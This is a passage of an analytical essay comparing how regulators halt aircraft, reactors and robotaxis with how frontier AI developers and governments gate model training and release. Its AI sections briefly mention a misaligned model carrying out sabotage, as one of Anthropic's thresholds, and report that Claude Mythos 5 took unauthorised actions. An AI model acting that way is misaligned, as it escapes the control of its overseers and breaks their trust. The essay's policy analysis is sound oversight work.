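FAA staff estimated the remaining risk on December 3. They assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. They calculated that without a design change, a fleet of 4,800 MAX aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying until then.

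The decision looks less reckless over those seven months alone. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Some 350 aircraft flying for seven months accumulate about 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix would have been about 2%.

But this figure depends on the assumption about pilots, and there was already evidence against that assumption. By the end of November, investigators had described two crews who encountered the fault in the same aircraft on consecutive flights. The first landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and the second crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one crash in two encounters was about 2%. The FAA could reply that pilots now had instructions, but if half of all crews had failed to respond, the expected number of crashes before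 July would have been about one instead of 0.02.

Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's top safety official, later told the House committee that what the agency learned after the crash had not raised serious concerns for him, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. In February 2019, FAA officials described the crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between October 2018 and March 2019.

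On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX on March 11, and European regulators did so on March 12. The FAA did not ground it until March 13, when satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes.

The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, after 20 months. Before flying again, each aircraft needed new software that compared both sensors, ignored them if they disagreed, and pushed the nose down only once per event. Airlines also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors, make a check flight and train pilots in a simulator. Boeing had argued that pilots moving from the older 737 needed no simulator training for the MAX.

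### Delegated certification

Boeing employees had done much of the MAX's certification work on the FAA's behalf. Under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a unit inside a company to decide whether designs or individual aircraft meet the rules. The FAA chooses which of these decisions to make itself.

Manufacturers have more engineers than the FAA and know their own designs better. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The drawback of delegating is that the people making the findings depend on the company for pay and promotion. The FAA also can't decide which findings to keep for itself until it knows which ones matter, and Boeing had played down MCAS. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that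 the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts, so more FAA staff would not always have helped.

The FAA took over the final airworthiness check of each new MAX from Boeing in 2019. It did the same for each new 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors did the checks in alternating weeks. The two groups reported similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA decided to return the checks to Boeing (Funk, 2026, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy after*).

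This was a sensible way to test delegation, although Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing results. The test also covered only whether inspectors could tell if a finished aircraft matched an approved design, so it is little evidence of whether company engineers would correctly judge the severity of a new kind of failure.

### The MD-11 grounding

The FAA acted much faster after a UPS cargo jet crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, on November 4, 2025. The left engine of the MD-11, an ageing three-engine aircraft, detached during take-off. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

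UPS grounded its MD-11s before the FAA acted, AVweb reports in *FAA Grounds the MD-11*. Broderick's *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues* reports that Boeing, which had inherited the design from McDonnell Douglas, also recommended a grounding. On November 8 the FAA prohibited all MD-11 flights until airlines had inspected and repaired their aircraft using an FAA-approved method. In its order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), which covered 109 American aircraft, the FAA acknowledged that investigators were still looking for the cause. A week later it extended the ban to the MD-10 and DC-10, which have similar engine mounts.

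Not knowing the cause made this decision easier for the FAA in one respect. After the Lion Air crash, officials had a plausible explanation and a procedure for pilots, which gave them a reason to let the MAX keep flying. No procedure could help a crew whose engine might fall off for unknown reasons. Grounding a small fleet of old cargo aircraft was also far cheaper than grounding Boeing's best-selling passenger jet, and both Boeing and the largest operator affected supported the decision.

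But the fast grounding came after years of missed warnings. Investigators found fatigue cracks in a bearing that helped hold the engine to the wing. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates accidents, Boeing told airlines in a 2011 letter that the same type of bearing had failed four times, on three aircraft. Boeing concluded that such a failure would not endanger a flight. McDonnell Douglas had reached the opposite conclusion in a 1980 bulletin, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

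The classification determined how thoroughly the part was inspected for cracks. Boeing added a better inspection to its maintenance manual but not to the federally approved schedule that would have required it. UPS relied on Boeing's judgement and did not adopt the inspection. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to lengthen the interval for a detailed inspection from 19,900 flights to 29,260, even though Boeing had received seven reports of bearing flaws in aircraft that had not yet reached the original limit. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so the old schedule would have required a detailed inspection before the crash, according to *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (Funk, 2026). Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at a hearing in May 2026 that they had misunderstood the danger.

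That month the FAA lifted the ban for aircraft with a new bearing. Airlines must now replace the bearing every 4,000 flights, about a seventh of the relaxed inspection interval. Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that FedEx also put its pilots through a refresher course. Morgan McGarvey, the congressman for Louisville, had asked the FAA to ground the type permanently. UPS retired its MD-11s, but FedEx had most of its 29 back in service by September 30 and plans to use them until 2032, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). One of FedEx's MD-11s overran a runway in Miami in late November, and the NTSB is investigating.

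The FAA allowed these flights before the NTSB had formally determined the cause of the Louisville crash. The FAA already knew that the bearings had cracked, but if the NTSB identifies another contributing cause, the new bearing may not fully fix the problem.

### Davis-Besse

In the United States, the NRC had a chance to stop a reactor, Davis-Besse in Ohio, before any accident. Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor, and its cooling water contains boric acid. Control rods enter the steel reactor vessel through nozzles in its lid. In early 2001, inspectors at a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could shoot out of the lid, and the reactor would lose its cooling water through the hole.

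On August 3, 2001, the NRC asked owners of such reactors how they had inspected their nozzles. It wanted the plants most likely to have cracked nozzles to inspect them by December 31. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year, but then accepted a compromise date of February 16. FirstEnergy agreed to run the reactor slightly cooler in the meantime and to keep more safety equipment available.

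In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hand-sized cavity, more than six inches deep, through the lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick remained there, added to resist corrosion and not to hold pressure. The lining had bulged, and NRC researchers later estimated that it might have burst within about a year of further operation.

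The NRC had calculated the risk of a nozzle breaking off, but nobody had included the risk of a hole in the lid. The agency later estimated that the damage had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of causing a core-damage accident in the preceding year, which is sixty times the threshold for its worst rating.

There had been plenty of signs. Boric acid had built up on the lid for years, and workers had failed to remove all of it in 2000. Rust-coloured particles clogged air filters so quickly that staff had to change them every other day or so instead of monthly. FirstEnergy nevertheless gave the NRC a misleadingly favourable account of its past inspections. It later admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution, in addition to a $5.45 million fine from the NRC.

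The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that the agency had decided to wait largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The report also found that NRC staff had in effect demanded proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough. The NRC's chairman disputed the criticism and defended the staff's decision as a safety judgement.

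The cavity had been growing for years, so the six and a half weeks between the two dates probably made little difference to its size. But the compromise shows that the NRC could have stopped the plant without knowing about the corrosion. The NRC lacked good evidence that the nozzles were sound, and in its own draft order it treated that lack as sufficient grounds for a shutdown.

Restarting the reactor took two years. FirstEnergy replaced the lid with one from an unfinished plant in Michigan, repaired other safety equipment and changed much of its management. A special NRC panel worked through a list of conditions for restart, including an assessment of whether employees felt free to raise safety concerns. The reactor restarted in March 2004, by which time repairs and replacement electricity had cost FirstEnergy about $600 million.

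### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's whole nuclear fleet shut down without a general order. The country had 54 commercial reactors before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Each had to shut down for inspection roughly every 13 months, and companies customarily sought local governments' consent before important restarts. After the accident, that consent became much harder to get, and in July 2011 the national government also began requiring "stress tests" of how well each plant could withstand an earthquake or tsunami. Reactors kept shutting down for inspection and did not restart. The last operating reactor stopped in May 2012.

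Two reactors ran again for about a year, but none operated between September 2013 and August 2015. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), introduced much stricter standards, which took effect in July 2013. They require stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, more back-up power, and a second control centre for use after a terrorist attack. Existing reactors had to meet the standards before restarting, though some equipment had a later deadline.

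Zheng and colleagues explain that the law also lets the NRA suspend a reactor that no longer meets updated standards. When new evidence suggested that eruptions of the Daisen volcano were larger than engineers had assumed, the NRA ordered Kansai Electric to revise its plants' protection against ash, which could disable emergency power. It let the reactors run in the meantime because it saw no sign of an imminent eruption. Unlike American rules, Japanese rules don't provide for a formal cost-benefit analysis when the regulator wants improvements beyond the minimum.

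Under the new system, reactors have been shut down or kept shut because required work or evidence was missing. Sendai 1, the first to restart under the 2013 standards, shut down again for eight months in 2020 because its owner missed the deadline for the second control centre. In 2024 the NRA refused permission to restart Tsuruga 2 because the company, which had the burden of proof, could not rule out that a geological fault under the reactor was active.

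Courts can also order shutdowns. In 2016 a district court ordered the shutdown of the Takahama 3 reactor, which was operating and had passed the NRA's review. A higher court reversed the decision a year later.

By January 2026, 15 reactors had restarted. The fifteenth, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, belongs to TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. The NRA had effectively barred TEPCO from operating that plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security lapses there, so permission depended on security as well as the state of the equipment.

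### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

In 2011, government seismologists estimated an 87% chance of a major earthquake within 30 years in the fault zone near Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant. That May, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, to close it. He had no legal power to order the closure, but the company complied within days. It later applied to restart two of the reactors.

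A company making such an application has to estimate the strongest shaking that its plant must withstand. Chubu told the NRA that it simulated 20 versions of an earthquake and used the one closest to the average. In January 2026 it disclosed that in some cases staff had apparently produced many sets of 20 and picked one set. In others they had apparently chosen the version they wanted and then assembled 19 more so that it came closest to the average.

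This kind of selection can distort a result even if every simulation is sound. Suppose the strength of shaking in the representative earthquake varies randomly from set to set, with a standard deviation of 10%. If the company produces ten sets and keeps the one with the weakest shaking, it will on average understate the shaking by about 15%. The final document would still show 20 proper simulations and a representative earthquake close to their average.

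The NRA had largely accepted Chubu's estimate in 2023. It learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2025, and suspended its review of the Hamaoka plant after Chubu's disclosure. The plant had been shut since 2011, so no reactor there ran based on the false estimate, but the company lost years of work on its application.

### Cruise's driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for driverless cars on the state's roads. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. That August the DMV made it halve its fleet after several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine.

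On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and responded by pulling over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, seriously injuring her. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a crash, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed the officials video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video but had internet problems, and that they didn't describe what it showed. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on October 13.

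Twenty-two days after the accident, on October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. The DMV found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise could still test cars with a human at the wheel. Two days later, it voluntarily stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country.

The DMV had no numerical limit on crashes. A limit on deaths would have been of little use, because Cruise's roughly 5 million driverless miles were far too few to measure a death rate. One accident that someone else started is also weak evidence about a fleet's average safety. But every car ran the same software and could make the same mistake, and the DMV could no longer trust Cruise to report such mistakes.

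The DMV set no end date for the suspension, leaving Cruise to show that it had fixed the problems. Cruise updated the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted to filing a false report with a federal agency. It never regained the permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

### Who held the evidence

In each of these cases except the MD-11, a company withheld or misrepresented evidence that the regulator needed. Tsuruga 2's owner also rewrote some geological records in its application. Regulators rarely discovered this through routine checks. A congressional investigation revealed the slow simulator response, a repair exposed the Davis-Besse cavity, and a whistleblower disclosed the problem with Hamaoka's data.

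Punishing companies that mislead a regulator helps only if somebody is likely to catch them. FirstEnergy's penalties came to about $33 million, far less than the damage itself cost the company. The DMV probably created a stronger deterrent by treating the misleading account as a reason to withdraw permission.

The MD-11 is in some ways a harder problem, because nobody appears to have hidden the bearing failures. Boeing and the FAA had reports of them, and UPS had Boeing's letter. According to Aviation Week, UPS engineering director David Springer testified that the company was relying on "the data that's out there" and on whether anyone had called the problem safety-critical. The FAA and UPS accepted Boeing's judgement, so having three organisations involved gave little more protection than having one.

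### The default and the cost of stopping

| Case | Warning | Time until the stop | Length of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | First crash | 4½ months | 20 months |
| MD-11 | Crash in Louisville | 4 days | 6 months |
| Davis-Besse | NRC's request about nozzles | 6½ months | 2 years |
| Japan | Fukushima accident | Up to 14 months | At least 4 years for most reactors |
| Cruise | Pedestrian dragged | 22 days | Never regained its driverless permits |

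Stopping operations is expensive for the company and often harms other people too. AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* reports that the MD-11 ban could cost FedEx up to $175 million. Japan replaced most of its nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the higher prices led people to use less heating, causing more than 1,200 additional deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. The estimate doesn't count any accident that the shutdown may have prevented. It still suggests that stopping carries risks a regulator should consider, as the shortage of breathing machines during the Philips recall also showed.

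These costs affect decisions most when the system is already running and the regulator has to justify stopping it. FirstEnergy could point to a definite loss from shutting down early, while the NRC could point only to the possibility of a crack. In Japan, each reactor was already off when the argument about its safety began, so the company had to produce evidence that it was safe and paid for any delay.

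A grounding changes the default from flying to not flying, so the same evidence can lead to a different decision. In December 2018, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying despite an estimate of 15 future crashes. It is hard to imagine the agency letting a grounded aircraft return to service with the same estimate.

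## What frontier AI developers and governments require now

As of December 2026, a company can generally train a more capable frontier AI model, use it for its own research or release it unless somebody stops it, whereas Japan's reactors after Fukushima could not run until they had permission. Most of the criteria the company has to meet are in its own policies. European laws and American state laws require companies to disclose these policies. The US government asks companies to let it see powerful models before release, under terms it has not published.

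### Capability thresholds

Most company policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in an AI model that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. These thresholds measure hazard rather than risk because they do not account for how likely anyone is to misuse the model. The 250 bar litres that bring a vessel under Britain's boiler rules are also a measure of hazard. Capability thresholds are practical because testers can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds.

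At least 12 companies had published or announced policies for managing the dangers of frontier AI by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These policies mainly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. They often do not explicitly link a capability to the real-world harm it could cause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It has four thresholds. The table gives simplified versions of each threshold and the argument that Anthropic thinks any developer should be able to make after crossing it. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

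| Threshold | What the AI could do | What the developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop one | The same is true of well-funded teams |
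| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | It will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Neither state-backed attackers, the company's own staff nor the AI itself is likely to cause a catastrophe |

The right-hand column contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. It separately lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as they are now.

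### When Anthropic promises to stop

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a simpler rule for stopping. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

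The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

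If Anthropic and a rival with weak safeguards were three months apart, neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and not every competitor would be safe. This is probably the usual situation, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

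Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and it has no equivalent for boilers, because a factory that shuts down its boiler does not make the boiler next door more dangerous. But the argument is also a reason to have an outside authority that can stop all developers at once. Anthropic draws this conclusion itself, writing that third parties should probably decide which developers have to make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

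### The rest of Anthropic's safety gate

Anthropic's policy sets its targets in words, such as a "strong argument" that a catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, and does not specify which tests a model must pass. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in 2024 because it found that the most accurate ones changed too often. It now uses whichever evaluations it considers best at the time.

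Anthropic also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made them worse. It had completed one set three days late in the policy's first year. That delay was trivial, since an American reactor crew would have had about three weeks' grace on a three-month check. But a reactor's owner can't double the interval without the regulator's approval or a method the regulator has already accepted.

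The evidence goes into a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months with some passages removed. Each report has to describe the company's tests and safeguards, assess the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses words to express likelihood. For example, it says a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Aviation rules also use words such as "extremely improbable", but FAA guidance gives a number for each one.

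Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the report after it is approved. They must approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers already impose similar risks.

An outside expert must review the report if it covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer sees almost the entire report and publishes an opinion, but can't stop a model. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

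Some of this evidence can arrive after the step it concerns:

| Step | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Further training | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions |
| Internal use | A published risk analysis within 30 days, once Anthropic concludes that a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed |
| Public release | A published risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |

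Anthropic also reviews models before using them internally, and its August report describes the process. But employees may use a much riskier model for research, or the model may do research on its own, for weeks before the public learns about it.

### The release of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic applied this policy in September 2026, when it released the model described in its *System Card* (2026). It judged that the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, because the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make one. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

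Anthropic responded by releasing the model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.1, which had filters to block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters. Fable kept its predecessor's biological safeguards. For cybersecurity, where the model was stronger than any Anthropic had released before, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests. It had found no evidence of a critical way around the filters.

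Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research as low because the model was still far less capable than its human researchers. METR's findings were consistent with this. But Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests.

Restricting the looser version to vetted users was a sensible way to separate benefit from risk, much as some medicines are available only on prescription. The treatment of uncertainty is harder to assess. In 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. In 2026, it was unsure whether Fable 5.1 had crossed the higher weapons threshold and kept the existing biological safeguards, which may already have been strong enough. The higher estimate of misalignment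 risk did not delay the release either, and the policy does not set a level of assessed risk that would have delayed it.

### Crossing the automated research threshold

On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another release in two forms. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that, a day later, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for automated research.

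One way to meet this threshold is to double the pace of AI progress. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, their effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for much of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

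Although the threshold's definition included a number, experts could not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR read the full August report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In February, Anthropic had admitted that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

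Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think Mythos 5.2 itself had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. Relying on forecasts is reasonable because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that caused it is already finished. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic removed forecasts for future models from what METR could publish.

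Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications". Its policy calls for more ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The policy would require a delay only in the two situations involving competitors.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. The table compares Anthropic's framework with the versions OpenAI published in April 2025 and Google DeepMind published in September 2025.

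| | What should hold up a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No strong safety argument, but only in the two situations involving competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | "High" capability without sufficient safeguards holds up release; "critical" capability without them also holds up development | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them |
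| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" without an approved safety case holds up general release | A governance body within the company |

Of the three frameworks, OpenAI's has the clearest written rule for halting development. OpenAI wants to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it does not specify how low the probability of such harm must be, so whether safeguards are "sufficient" remains a matter of judgement. It may also relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. None of the three frameworks gives anyone outside the company the power to block a release.

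### How the frameworks score against other industries' practices

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, such as whether it defines the most risk it will accept. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". The criteria fall into four areas, and each area is worth a quarter of the total score. One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more reviewed all the results.

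| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of 12 companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score and Cohere, a smaller developer, the lowest at 8%. As the bottom row shows, a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score three times the median, so limits in the science of AI safety can't fully explain the low scores. Governance has the most room for improvement, and much of that improvement needs no new science. At least half of the companies scored zero on having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal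 auditors.

Other gaps are harder to close. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which a safety gate needs as its target, and 10% or less on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. The insulin pump's makers had the same weakness when they left allergies off their list of hazards.

The researchers scored written promises, which are only loosely related to safety. A company could score well with a capability threshold too high for any model to reach, or by making a promise it did not keep. Elon Musk's xAI had committed to share its test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Nobody has scored an airline or a reactor operator on the same scale, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not show how its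 risk management compares with theirs.

The study used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still included an unconditional commitment to pause that the company later dropped. It did find that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

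### European and state law

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. A company that signs must set criteria in advance for which risks it would accept, judge each model against them, and report to the AI Office when it puts the model on the European market.

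The company still writes the criteria, makes the first judgement, and can launch without the AI Office's approval. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission would usually act after a model's release, and only once it had made a case for doing so. This is closer to the FDA's power to order recalls than to its approval of new devices.

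California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from internal use. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law does not give the state power to block a release.

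Fining a company for breaking its own promises gives it an incentive to promise less. The fine is also small, even compared with the penalties that Davis-Besse's owner paid.

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later adjustments. Like the boiler threshold, this is a crude measure of hazard, and better training methods are making it cruder. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, including some that were the most capable of their time.

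New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's, but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature's original version would have regulated the model itself, by prohibiting companies from releasing one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that rule, which left the state without a power to block releases.

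### The federal review

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them and calls for a voluntary framework for evaluating the models. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

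The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered and who had access to it. Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review, or to release a model over an official's objection. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell what a model has to pass, or whether missing evidence counts against it.

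The government may have other ways to stop a model, such as export controls, which would not depend on a company's consent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) refers to Claude Fable 5 coming back from an "export ban" in July, but a post on a personal software blog is weak evidence. Amodei has proposed a law that would let the government block both releases and internal use through a well-defined process, which suggests that no such process exists yet.

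The White House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own proposal for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Such evaluators could address a problem in the Philips, Boeing and Davis-Besse cases, where the company had evidence that the regulator lacked. But access alone would not let evaluators stop a release, and a recommendation does not oblige companies to grant that access.

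### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

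*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The pause resembles a safety gate because Anthropic held back the next step until its safeguards improved, without waiting for an accident. But the passage contains no test for whether Anthropic has met that standard. If training starts in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company met a criterion or decided that it had waited long enough.

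Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve future models. This rule is easier to check, but it sets a length of time rather than a level of safety. Unlike the deadline for examining a British boiler, it has no stop rule, so the wait ends after 14 days whatever testers find. The wait is still useful if testers spend it testing the model, and it covers internal use, which most release rules don't. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

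Neither measure is likely to slow AI progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of its research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These forecasts are speculative, but the main reason for the small effect is that researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

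An earlier pause had clearer conditions for ending, at least for some staff. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. These criteria resemble the list of conditions for restarting Davis-Besse, except that there the regulator decided when the owner had met them.

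Anthropic has also shown that it can set itself a measurable safety goal. It runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method that would find at least as many serious weaknesses in its filters for chemical and biological weapons as all the bounty participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. The goal had a target, a measure and a deadline, but no stop rule. Anthropic describes such goals as "not hard commitments", so missing this one would not have delayed a model.

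## Whether the risk of an AI system can be measured well enough

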